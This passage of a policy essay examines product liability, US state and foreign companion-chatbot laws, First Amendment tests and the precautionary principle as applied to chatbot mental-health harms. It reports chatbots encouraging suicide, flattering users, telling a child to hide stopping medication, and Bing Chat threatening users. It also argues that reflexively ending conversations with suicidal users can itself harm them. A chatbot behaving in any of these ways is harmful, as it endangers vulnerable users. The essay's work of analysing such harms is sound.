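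The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, which avoids the American dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. Damage includes "medically recognised" harm to psychological health. A psychotic episode or a depressive illness should qualify, even though AI-associated psychosis is not a diagnosis. Grief over the shutdown of a companion chatbot probably wouldn't qualify.

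Under the directive, claimants who present enough facts to make their case plausible can also ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. A law that sets safety requirements for chatbots could therefore make later claims easier to win, even if it doesn't address damages.

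If a product is defective and the injury is of a kind "typically consistent" with the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. That might help the family of a user whose chatbot encouraged suicide, but it is less clear that delusions are a typical result of a chatbot's flattery. The court also presumes causation when technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, as long as the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

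European courts could already infer causation without scientific agreement. In 2017 the EU's highest court considered a man who had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The court held that national judges may rely on facts such as the timing and the lack of any family history, as long as they don't treat such facts as automatic proof. This is perhaps too generous to claimants, since such facts will sometimes be coincidence. The bereaved parents of a chatbot user could make a similar argument and support it with a complete log of the conversations.

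### Does liability make chatbots safer?

The case for liability is that it doesn't depend on a legislature foreseeing each danger, and that it makes companies hand over evidence, as when executives had to testify in the K.G.M. trial. Lawsuits may also change products before any ruling. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that, after families sued, Character.AI added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The company was also under political pressure, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause of these changes.

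Lawsuits are also slow. The lead case in the Los Angeles social media litigation dates from 2022, the first verdict came in 2026, and the appeal is still to come. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) therefore argues that Congress should require companies to test for foreseeable harm to children before release, with the courts as a backstop. That division seems sensible, since courts can compensate families but can't test a chatbot before a child uses it.

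A more serious objection is that liability could make chatbots less helpful to suicidal people. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, predict that companies will respond by ending conversations or repeating a crisis line number at any sign of distress, which some users find alienating. They cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. Nobody can verify these accounts, and the study had no comparison group, but it would be unreasonable to assume they are all mistaken.

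The incentive they describe is real. Suppose a chatbot talks to 100,000 suicidal users, keeps 20 of them alive and causes two deaths. The company may face two lawsuits, and it earns nothing for saving the 20. If it refused all such conversations, it would avoid both lawsuits, but 18 more people would die. The families of the 20 could sue too, but a death is much harder to blame on anyone when the conversation never took place.

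Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider shielding companies from liability. A broad shield would also cover a chatbot that tells a suicidal teenager to hide his plans, and protecting that would not help users. Lawmakers would do better to limit liability to replies that a competent crisis volunteer would never give, and to protect companies whose chatbots keep talking to suicidal users in ways shown to help. Courts could then also treat abruptly ending these conversations as a design defect, but a claimant would need evidence that doing so makes people worse, and nobody appears to have run a trial to test this.

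## On what evidence have chatbot laws been passed, and will courts accept it?

State legislatures have not waited for lawsuits, which deal with one company at a time. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer suicidal users to help. Legislators relied mostly on news stories, lawsuits and expert warnings, and they generally did not have better evidence for the heavier duties. This evidence may be enough for rules that courts treat as regulating product design, but it is probably too weak for many rules that courts treat as limits on speech. No court appears to have ruled on a companion chatbot law yet.

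### California's two laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, began as a stricter bill based on thin evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the staff analysis of an early draft, refers to "many studies and reports" on the addictive nature of chatbots, but the evidence it quotes is press coverage of two lawsuits, an essay in *MIT Technology Review* and a report by OpenAI. One lawsuit concerned Sewell Setzer. The other concerned J.F., a 17-year-old with autism who began cutting himself and lost 20 pounds during six months of using Character.AI. OpenAI's report mentioned testers who wrote things like "This is our last day together" to GPT-4o. The company considered such messages apparently benign but worth studying.

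The draft of California's companion chatbot bill would have stopped chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and would have required outside audits. The final analysis, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), records that amendments "significantly narrow" the duties and remove the audits. The ban on unpredictable rewards was also removed. The Assembly then passed the bill by 59 votes to 1. Companies must now have a protocol for suicidal users, tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and remind minors every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

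These duties are light, and the evidence was about good enough for them. But it was a mistake to cut the draft's requirement that companies report how often a chatbot had itself brought up suicide, which would have been direct evidence about the product. From July 2027 they will instead report how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. A high number of referrals could mean that many users are distressed, that the detector is very sensitive, or both.

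Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The version legislators examined in July, which may differ in detail from the final law, set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, required yearly independent audits, and banned "excessively sycophantic" replies to children.

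The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) sets out much more evidence for that version than there was for SB 243. The staff list eight cases in which somebody alleged or suspected that a chatbot had contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. Three of the eight involved users aged 18, 20 and 23, whom a law for children would not have protected. The staff also quote a letter from 42 attorneys general that passes on parents' complaints, including one that a chatbot told a child to stop taking psychiatric medication and explained how to hide it.

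The best study in the analysis is an experiment on sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues at Stanford. AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. This supports the idea that flattery distorts people's judgment, but doesn't show that it makes anybody ill. The staff also cite OpenAI's estimate that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate includes no comparison with non-users.

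The analysis gives no reason for setting the time limits at one hour and two hours. The trial that blocked people's access to AI gives little support for limiting total use, since the heaviest users did not benefit most. A nighttime limit would have a better rationale, because lost sleep can help trigger mania, but the July version restricted only notifications, not conversations, during certain hours.

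### Bans and near-bans

New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal users, and a referral to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The penalty can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law passed as part of the state budget. In her announcement, the governor cited rising use and warnings from "some experts" as the grounds for it (reproduced in Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*).

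A year later Governor Kathy Hochul signed a far more restrictive law for minors. From 1 January 2027 it bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature in companion chatbots, and a company that breaks it could have to pay damages, destroy data or shut down its chatbot (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The banned features include pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. Companies must also check users' ages and offer at least one method that doesn't need a government ID (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Hochul publicly justified the law by citing "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). Those incidents are a good reason to ban replies that encourage self-harm, but a much weaker reason to ban the other features.

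Connecticut's law went further, forbidding companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Newsom had vetoed a similar California bill in 2025 because he thought it could amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because a language model's replies aren't scripted. A company can make harmful replies rare, but it can hardly prove that its chatbot is incapable of them. A rule that looks like a design standard could therefore have the same effect as a withdrawal from the market, which needs much stronger evidence than a design standard does.

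Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Companies may not offer therapy by AI, and licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work but not to make therapeutic decisions. Fines reach $10,000 per violation. The state's announcement cited news reports, including one about a chatbot that recommended a "small hit of meth" to a fictional user recovering from addiction. A product test like this is a fair reason to require safer replies but a poor reason to ban a whole category of product, especially this one, because chatbots built to deliver therapy are the only kind with repeated trial evidence of benefit. People in Illinois can still discuss their depression with a general assistant that nobody has tested as a treatment.

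Australia imposed its chatbot duties through industry codes, which the online safety regulator can enforce with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Since March 2026, companies have had to stop companion chatbots from having sexual conversations with children or encouraging them to self-harm, and to check users' ages where that risk exists. The regulator, Julie Inman Grant, had cited anecdotal reports of children as young as 10 spending up to five hours a day with AI companions. Australian law lets the regulator register a code that offers "appropriate community safeguards", so she did not have to prove that chatbots cause any particular illness.

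The table puts the six measures in rough order of burden.

| Measure | Main duties | In force | Evidence that officials cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, all users | Disclose AI; refer users in crisis | November 2025 | Rising use; expert warnings |
| California SB 243 | The same, plus breaks for minors and annual reports | January 2026; reports from July 2027 | Two lawsuits in the news; an essay; OpenAI's observations |
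| Australia's codes | Block harmful content for minors; check ages | March 2026 | Anecdotal reports about children |
| California SB 1119 | Time limits, alerts to parents, audits | Main duties by July 2027 in the July version | Eight individual cases; parents' and doctors' reports; an experiment on flattery |
| New York, minors | Ban a dozen features; check ages | January 2027 | "Tragic incidents" |
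| Illinois | No therapy by AI | August 2025 | News reports, including a test with an invented patient |

If heavier duties rested on stronger evidence, the last column would improve from top to bottom. It improves as far as SB 1119 and then gets worse. No official cited a cohort study showing that chatbots raise the rate of any illness, because none exists. (Public statements and staff analyses don't capture everything legislators knew, so the real basis for some of these laws may have been better than it looks.)

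Still, a law's burden is only a rough guide to how much evidence it needs. A few transcripts are enough to justify banning chatbots from telling children to secretly stop taking their medication, even with a large fine. Limited evidence is a bigger problem for duties that take away something people might want or need, such as a second hour of conversation or a therapy app that works.

Two proposals would add duties that these six measures lack. China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that required a human to take over the conversation when a user talks explicitly about suicide. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime to provide chatbots that encourage suicide.

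### Can companies detect suicidal users with "evidence-based" methods?

Some legislators tried to raise the quality of the evidence by writing a standard for it into the duty itself. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. Tobey and colleagues treat this as nearly unique, but SB 243 contains the same phrase in its section on annual reports. Oregon requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how to respond when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a crisis referral. None of these laws lists acceptable methods.

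A company probably could not find an evidence-based way to detect suicide risk in chatbot users. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, a Future of Privacy Forum article, Hanson reports knowing of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicide or self-harm outside clinical settings. Prediction is also hard in clinical settings. Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies in 2017 and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance.

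But most of the laws require a company to notice when a user *expresses* suicidal thoughts, which is easier than predicting what the user will do. Language models handle explicit statements fairly well, as Hanson acknowledges, but they are much less reliable with indirect ones. In one test, a user wrote of wondering about death lately, "but not how or when it would happen", and the model took this as a philosophical remark and gave no crisis information. Models can also miss explicit statements, as when OpenAI's health tool stopped showing its crisis banner after researchers added normal laboratory results.

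To validate a detector, researchers would have to compare its flags with clinicians' independent assessments of the same users, including users who never mention death. Clinicians already use tested questionnaires, such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, to ask directly about wishes to die, plans and past attempts. A chatbot could ask the same questions after a worrying remark. That would be better than guessing from tone, but researchers would have to check whether people answer a chatbot as they would a nurse.

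How accurate the detector has to be depends on what happens next. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 children express suicidal thoughts to a chatbot in a month, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others:

Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

False alarms: 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980

About two in three flags would be wrong. If a flag only brings up a crisis line number, 1,980 children see a message they didn't need and 900 see one they did, which is a good trade. If a flag alerts parents, 1,980 families receive a frightening message about a child who wasn't suicidal, and some children will learn not to confide in anything that might alert their parents. Under SB 1119, detection triggers both responses. The detector might be accurate enough to justify the referral but not the alert, and a phrase like "evidence-based" doesn't distinguish between the two.

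Better detection also needs data that privacy laws protect. Under Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, a company that infers from somebody's messages that they may be suicidal has created health data, and the Act restricts what it can do with that inference. Removing names and dates from clinical conversations makes them safer to share, but can also remove context that a model needs to learn from. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by naming a test and setting the minimum share of suicidal messages that a detector must catch and the maximum rate of false alarms. New York's "reasonable efforts" is vaguer than "evidence-based methods", but it doesn't imply that an established method exists.

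### How much proof the First Amendment demands

Legislators can pass a law based on anecdotes if they have the votes. The evidence matters more when a company challenges the law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The court then has to decide what kind of rule the law is, which largely determines how much the state must prove.

| How the court sees the rule | Evidence the state needs | Possible chatbot example |
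| --- | --- | --- |
| It restricts speech because of its content (*strict scrutiny*) | Proof that the harm is real and the restriction necessary | No flattering replies |
| It burdens speech whatever the content (*intermediate scrutiny*) | Reasonable inferences from substantial evidence | A daily time limit |
| It compels a factual, uncontroversial disclosure | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim; the statement must be true | "You are talking to an AI" |
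| It regulates a product or conduct and not speech (*rational basis*) | Any plausible reason | Deletion of stored conversations |

The evidence courts require varies widely with the standard of review. The Supreme Court held in 1993 that under rational basis review, a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence". A state defending a law under strict scrutiny can lose even if it presents years of published research.

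#### Violent video games

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, by seven votes to two, a California law banning the sale of violent video games to minors. California had relied on psychologists' studies linking such games to aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that most of the research showed only correlation, and that California admitted it could not show a direct causal link. The state argued that legislators may make a reasonable prediction when studies conflict. Scalia replied that this was true only under intermediate scrutiny. When a law restricts speech because of its content, he wrote, the state bears the risk of uncertainty, and "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

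Some of the video game studies were experimental rather than correlational. In one type of experiment, players made louder noises for a few minutes after a violent game than after a peaceful one. Scalia still considered such effects tiny and no different from those of cartoons, which California had not restricted. The evidence on chatbots is open to the same objection. The randomised trial of sycophancy found only a small effect on satisfaction with social life, and the associations in the follow-up surveys were weak or inconsistent.

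*Brown* also makes chatbot laws harder to defend where companies already have voluntary safeguards. The games industry had a voluntary rating system that kept most violent games from unaccompanied children, and the Court thought this left California little to fix. Several chatbot companies now offer parental controls, and OpenAI has announced alerts to parents of teenagers in acute distress, so the companies could argue that a mandate would add little. The state's best answer is that a company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard at any time.

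Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He included long lists of studies on both sides and argued that judges should defer to legislators on such technical questions. His rule would be more workable for chatbots, since judges are badly placed to settle disputes among psychologists. But it would also have let states restrict books or films on the same kind of evidence, which is presumably why it attracted so little support.

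#### Age checks

The Court was much less demanding in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas had required websites to check users' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, six to three. Minors have no right to see such material, so the majority saw the burden on adults as a side effect of keeping children out. Texas did not have to prove that pornography injures children, because the Court had ruled in 1968 that states may keep such material from minors without "scientifically certain" evidence of harm.

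A state can use this reasoning to defend a chatbot law that regulates sexual content. Georgia's law fits best, because it requires companies to estimate ages only in proportion to the risk that minors will reach sexually explicit features. Requiring an age check for an entire companion service is legally riskier, since most of what a companion chatbot writes is not obscene for anyone.

In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law that required age checks before people could download apps. In the opinion, available on FindLaw, he compared the law to making every bookshop check every customer's age at the door. According to Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025), he acknowledged that the dangers children face online include suicides after conversations with chatbots. He still blocked the law, which covered far more speech than those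 harms involved, because "however compelling the policy concerns", it probably violated the First Amendment.

#### Disclosures and warnings

States can require companies to disclose plain facts without much evidence of harm. Courts should readily uphold a required notice that the user is talking to an AI, because it is true and undisputed. The state doesn't have to show that the notice works, so a court could uphold it even if it turned out to be useless.

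A health warning is different because its truth may be disputed. Colorado required social media companies to tell minors how their products affect health, and a federal judge blocked the requirement in November 2025 because it likely violated the First Amendment (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025)). NetChoice, the trade association that brought the case, has since challenged warning labels in California (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and New York. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, argues that the government may not force websites to speak for it.

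This departs from the usual practice of requiring less evidence for lighter burdens. A warning costs a company almost nothing, and drug regulators impose one on modest evidence. But a state that ordered chatbots to carry the notice "This product can cause psychosis" would need to show that the claim is true, and at present it couldn't. "Some users have reported delusions after long conversations" would be much easier to defend. SB 243 requires something in between, a statement that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this assumes all such chatbots are risky. The objection seems overstated, given the word "may", but a legal challenge would start with the same argument.

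Reporting duties carry a similar risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a block on the part of another California law that made companies assess and report whether children might come across harmful content on their services. The judges thought it forced companies to give opinions on contested questions. SB 243's duty to report the number of crisis referrals should be safer, because that number is a fact. SB 1119's risk assessments are more open to legal challenge, because they require companies to judge the likelihood of severe emotional harm.

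### Is a chatbot's reply speech or design?

California's legislative staff think most of SB 1119 avoids the strict test because a chatbot isn't a speaker. They rely partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 social media case that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI makes more of the choices. A language model generates its replies word by word, and often no human at the company intended the result. The staff conclude, in the words of the law professor Cass Sunstein, that an AI "operating on its own" can be stopped. A Florida judge was also not prepared, at an early stage of the Setzer case, to treat Character.AI's output as speech.

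The weakness of this argument is that the First Amendment also protects listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for permission to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court protected the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it, since the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights. *Brown* likewise involved children's access to games that other people had made. By the same reasoning, users can have a right to a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot has no rights. Sunstein himself points out that restricting what an AI produces might violate people's rights.

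The staff also argue that the bill mostly covers things for which a human adult would be liable if he said them to a child. This is probably right for supplying a suicide method but less certain for encouraging suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. In 2014 the state's supreme court held that Minnesota could punish him for assisting a suicide but not merely for encouraging or advising one. His victims were adults, and courts would surely give a state more room to protect a 13-year-old. The argument fails for flattery, however, because no adult has ever been held liable simply for flattering a teenager.

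Recent rulings on social media suggest that states do better in court when a rule concerns how a service works. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors. Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, mentions findings that link such feeds to poorer sleep, depression and self-harm. But the judge seems to have ruled for the state mainly because the feeds were not considered the companies' speech. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that the judge considered them more like a "mirror" of each user's interests. The state could therefore win without settling whether the feeds cause these harms.

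A chatbot, particularly a sycophantic one, reflects its user in some ways, but unlike a feed, which only ranks other people's sentences, it writes new ones. The ruling is therefore most useful for defending rules on the features around a conversation, such as stored memories and night-time notifications, and less useful for defending a ban on particular replies.

Courts have split over limits on access to social media. In February 2026 a judge blocked a Virginia law that restricted children under 16 to an hour a day on each social media service unless a parent agreed to more (Bissell, in *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors*). California's time limits for chatbots are uncomfortably similar. Another judge blocked an Arkansas law in April (Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026)). But in June a federal appeal court sided with Ohio over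 its restrictions on minors. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who opposes such laws, complains that the majority opinion opens with horror stories about social media and ignores the research that complicates them. If he is right, some judges will accept roughly the kind of evidence that legislators have been using for chatbot laws.

Most of these rulings are preliminary. The judge decides who is likely to win and who would suffer more from waiting, and a full trial could turn out differently. The nearest thing to a ruling on a chatbot law came in September 2026, when a judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make nude images of real people. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favoured the state. Causation was easy to show in that case because the image is itself the injury. It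 is harder to show for a companion chatbot's flattery, which can injure someone only by affecting their mind, perhaps over a year.

Nine of the twelve companion laws take effect only in 2027, so the first real court challenges will probably come then. In SB 1119, the ban on giving a child instructions for suicide should survive whichever legal test a court applies, because the rule is narrow and the state's interest is extremely strong. The requirement to delete stored conversations by default looks like a rule about product design. Courts could uphold or strike down the time limits. The ban on excessive sycophancy is the most vulnerable, because the studies behind it measure small changes in attitude and because an official would have to read the replies to decide whether a company had broken it. Courts treat that as a sign that a rule regulates content. The July version of the bill included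 a severability clause, which would let a court strike out that ban and leave the crisis protocols and audits in force.

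## Should regulators wait for proof or act on suspicion?

The First Amendment affects whether a US chatbot law survives in court, but it doesn't determine how much evidence a government should want before writing one. Environmental and health regulators have argued over that question for half a century, mostly in terms of the *precautionary principle*, the view that a lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself justify postponing protection against serious harm. Courts in the US and Europe have let regulators act on incomplete evidence, but not on speculation alone. Most people arguing about chatbots accept some duties on weak evidence, but they disagree about which ones, and about whether acting too soon or waiting too long would be the worse mistake.

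### Weak and strong versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) quotes its rule that, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

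This is a weak form of the principle. It rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't require a government to act or specify what it should do. Someone could accept it and still oppose every chatbot law on the grounds that none is cost-effective.

A strong form of the precautionary principle treats uncertainty as a reason to regulate, usually by making the producer prove that its product is safe. It might keep a companion chatbot off the market until its maker shows that it doesn't raise the risk of suicide. By the earlier calculation for cohort studies, ruling out even a 50% increase would take roughly a million participants. Few companies could run such a study, so in practice the requirement would be a ban.

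The Commission's position lies between the two. A government may invoke the principle only after somebody has identified a possible harm and scientists have evaluated the available data, and only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. The government can then still decide to do nothing, fund research or inform the public. If it does impose a measure, the Commission wants the measure to be:

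- proportionate to the level of protection the government has chosen, without aiming for zero risk;
- non-discriminatory, and consistent with the treatment of similar risks;
- based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting;
- open to review as new evidence arrives;
- capable of making somebody responsible for producing the missing evidence.

Illinois's ban on AI therapy does badly on consistency, because it leaves general assistants free to discuss the same problems.

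The Commission ties review to scientific progress rather than a fixed date, so a measure can stay in force as long as the data are inconclusive. The boxed warning on varenicline showed that this is risky unless somebody is doing the research, so the last condition on the list is very important.

The burden of proof normally stays with the people who allege a danger. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions. The Commission would let governments shift the burden to producers of other products, but only case by case.

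### Lead, benzene and antibiotics

The D.C. Circuit strongly defended precaution in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). About 90% of US petrol contained lead at the time, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut lead to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. The law allowed the agency to restrict additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that this wording required proof of actual harm.

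Such proof was hard to get because people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. An average adult absorbed 20 to 30 micrograms a day from food alone, and once lead was in the blood, nobody could tell where it had come from. An earlier panel of the same court had set the rule aside, but the judges upheld it by five votes to four. They reasoned that a "significant risk of harm" was enough, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. The EPA could also consider how much lead from petrol added to people's total exposure.

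Depression and suicide also have many causes, so the second part of the ruling is useful to anyone regulating chatbots. The comparison is weaker on whether there is a danger at all, because even the manufacturers accepted that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, while nobody has established that any amount of conversation with a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic.

Four years later the Supreme Court was stricter with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects US workers. *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* (2011) explains that OSHA had cut the permitted exposure to benzene, an industrial solvent, from 10 parts per million to one. Benzene causes cancer at high exposures, but there was little direct evidence about exposures as low as 10 parts per million. OSHA relied on its policy of presuming that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless the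 industry proved otherwise.

In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new exposure limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA could not leave the burden of proof to the industry. In a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, he said the agency had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. OSHA did not have to prove that any worker had fallen ill at that level. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be.

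A test like this is hard to apply when the numbers are poor. The 28 cases of AI psychosis at Vanderbilt were about one in 7,700 patients, or one in 770 if doctors recorded only a tenth of such cases. The first number is well below one in a thousand and the second is above it. (The comparison is loose in any case, because worsened psychosis is not death.)

Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) argues that if courts insist on quantified risks, agencies writing climate rules must choose between doing nothing and pretending to be more certain than they are. In the benzene case, the demand for numbers delayed the rule but did not prevent it. OSHA adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987, after estimating the risk.

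The EU's Court of First Instance set a standard between proof and suspicion in 2002. Farmers had been adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer, to animal feed to speed up growth. The EU banned this use because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related medicines less effective. Pfizer sued, and the court rejected all of its claims, according to an abstract from the UN Environment Programme. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment, quotes the court's ruling that regulators don't need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk" but can't rely on a "purely hypothetical approach" based on conjecture. Before acting, they must assess how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

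Several chatbot harms would pass the Pfizer test. Logs and product tests show chatbots encouraging suicidal users and discouraging treatment, so neither danger is hypothetical. Psychosis in previously healthy people would probably pass narrowly, because the evidence is a few case reports and a plausible mechanism. The worry that too many chatbots will overwhelm users with choice would fail.

The three courts were partly applying different laws. The Clean Air Act used "endanger", while the workplace law required standards to be "reasonably necessary". Legislators can therefore set an evidence threshold through their choice of words, and they should do so deliberately. Connecticut's law covers companion chatbots that are foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions with minors, which is a lower threshold than any of the three courts applied.

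### When precaution is itself a risk

Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle defeats itself. If governments must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, they can neither regulate nor decline to regulate, because either might cause it. Requiring a drug's maker to prove it safe before selling it protects people from side effects, but it also leaves some patients untreated. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some risks, usually those that come easily to mind. This is a danger with chatbots because suicides make the news far more often than prevented suicides.

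The aftermath of the lead rule partly supports him. Petrol companies replaced lead with MTBE, a cheap additive that also reduced smog. Within about two decades, leaking underground tanks, tens of thousands of them, had polluted groundwater across the US with MTBE (McGarity 2019, *MTBE*). Removing lead was still very probably right, since the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. But McGarity identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented the MTBE crisis or made it much smaller. Regulators should therefore be as careful about a replacement as about the original product.

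Before banning a fuel additive under the Clean Air Act, the EPA had to find that its likely replacement would not be equally dangerous. A chatbot law could include a similar requirement. Before closing companion apps to teenagers, a regulator would have to say where those teenagers would probably go instead and whether they would be any safer there.

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein's objection applies only to the strong form, and he largely accepts this. The Commission's version already requires governments to compare the costs of acting and not acting, and to consider less restrictive alternatives. This is a good reply, but it leaves the principle offering much less guidance, because the comparison then decides what a government should do. The principle still prevents a company from ending the argument by pointing out that harm hasn't been proved, as tobacco companies did for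 decades.

Sunstein's objection is weakest against narrow duties, because a rule against a few dangerous replies creates hardly any risk of its own, whereas a rule that made chatbots end every conversation about suicide could easily cause deaths.

### Does demanding evidence prevent it?

The recent dispute began over AI in general. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI models, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting the standard of evidence too high can itself prevent anyone from meeting it.

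One argument against waiting for proof is that companies hold much of the evidence and may not share it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies have a reason not to write such things down, because lawyers commonly warn them that an opponent could show the document to a jury. Some harms also take much longer to study than others. A researcher can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot gives out suicide methods, but might need years to find out whether it changes how teenagers make friends. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore tend to neglect harms that companies keep private and harms that take a long time to measure.

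Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what a company may do with its AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how the company goes about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive, and requiring nutrition labels is process. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

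The distinction suits chatbots well, because much of the best evidence about them is on companies' servers. However, Casper and colleagues too readily treat the drawbacks of process rules as minor. Detailed reports on suicidal conversations would be far more informative than California's count of crisis referrals, but they could expose very private messages. Reports can also mislead, because a company that searches hard for incidents will find more than one that barely looks, so the more careful company may appear more dangerous.

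Industry groups worry that companies would be producing the evidence for heavier rules against themselves. Casper and colleagues answer that heavier rules would follow only if legislators found the information persuasive. That is a fair answer if the information is good, but raw counts can mislead people, as the reports of suicide among varenicline users did.

The two camps are closer than they appear. Casper and colleagues mainly target an article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". Bommasani and his co-authors also support incident reporting and monitoring, but they don't say what regulators should do about them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should require companies to do this reporting and monitoring.

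### Minimum viable evidence

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. An inquest in London attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content harms people. According to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, her father had her phone, but technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her final months.

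Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and leave it to outside scientists who lack money and data. Good causal evidence then arrives too late for governments to use. Because companies face little regulation, they have little reason to fund the research.

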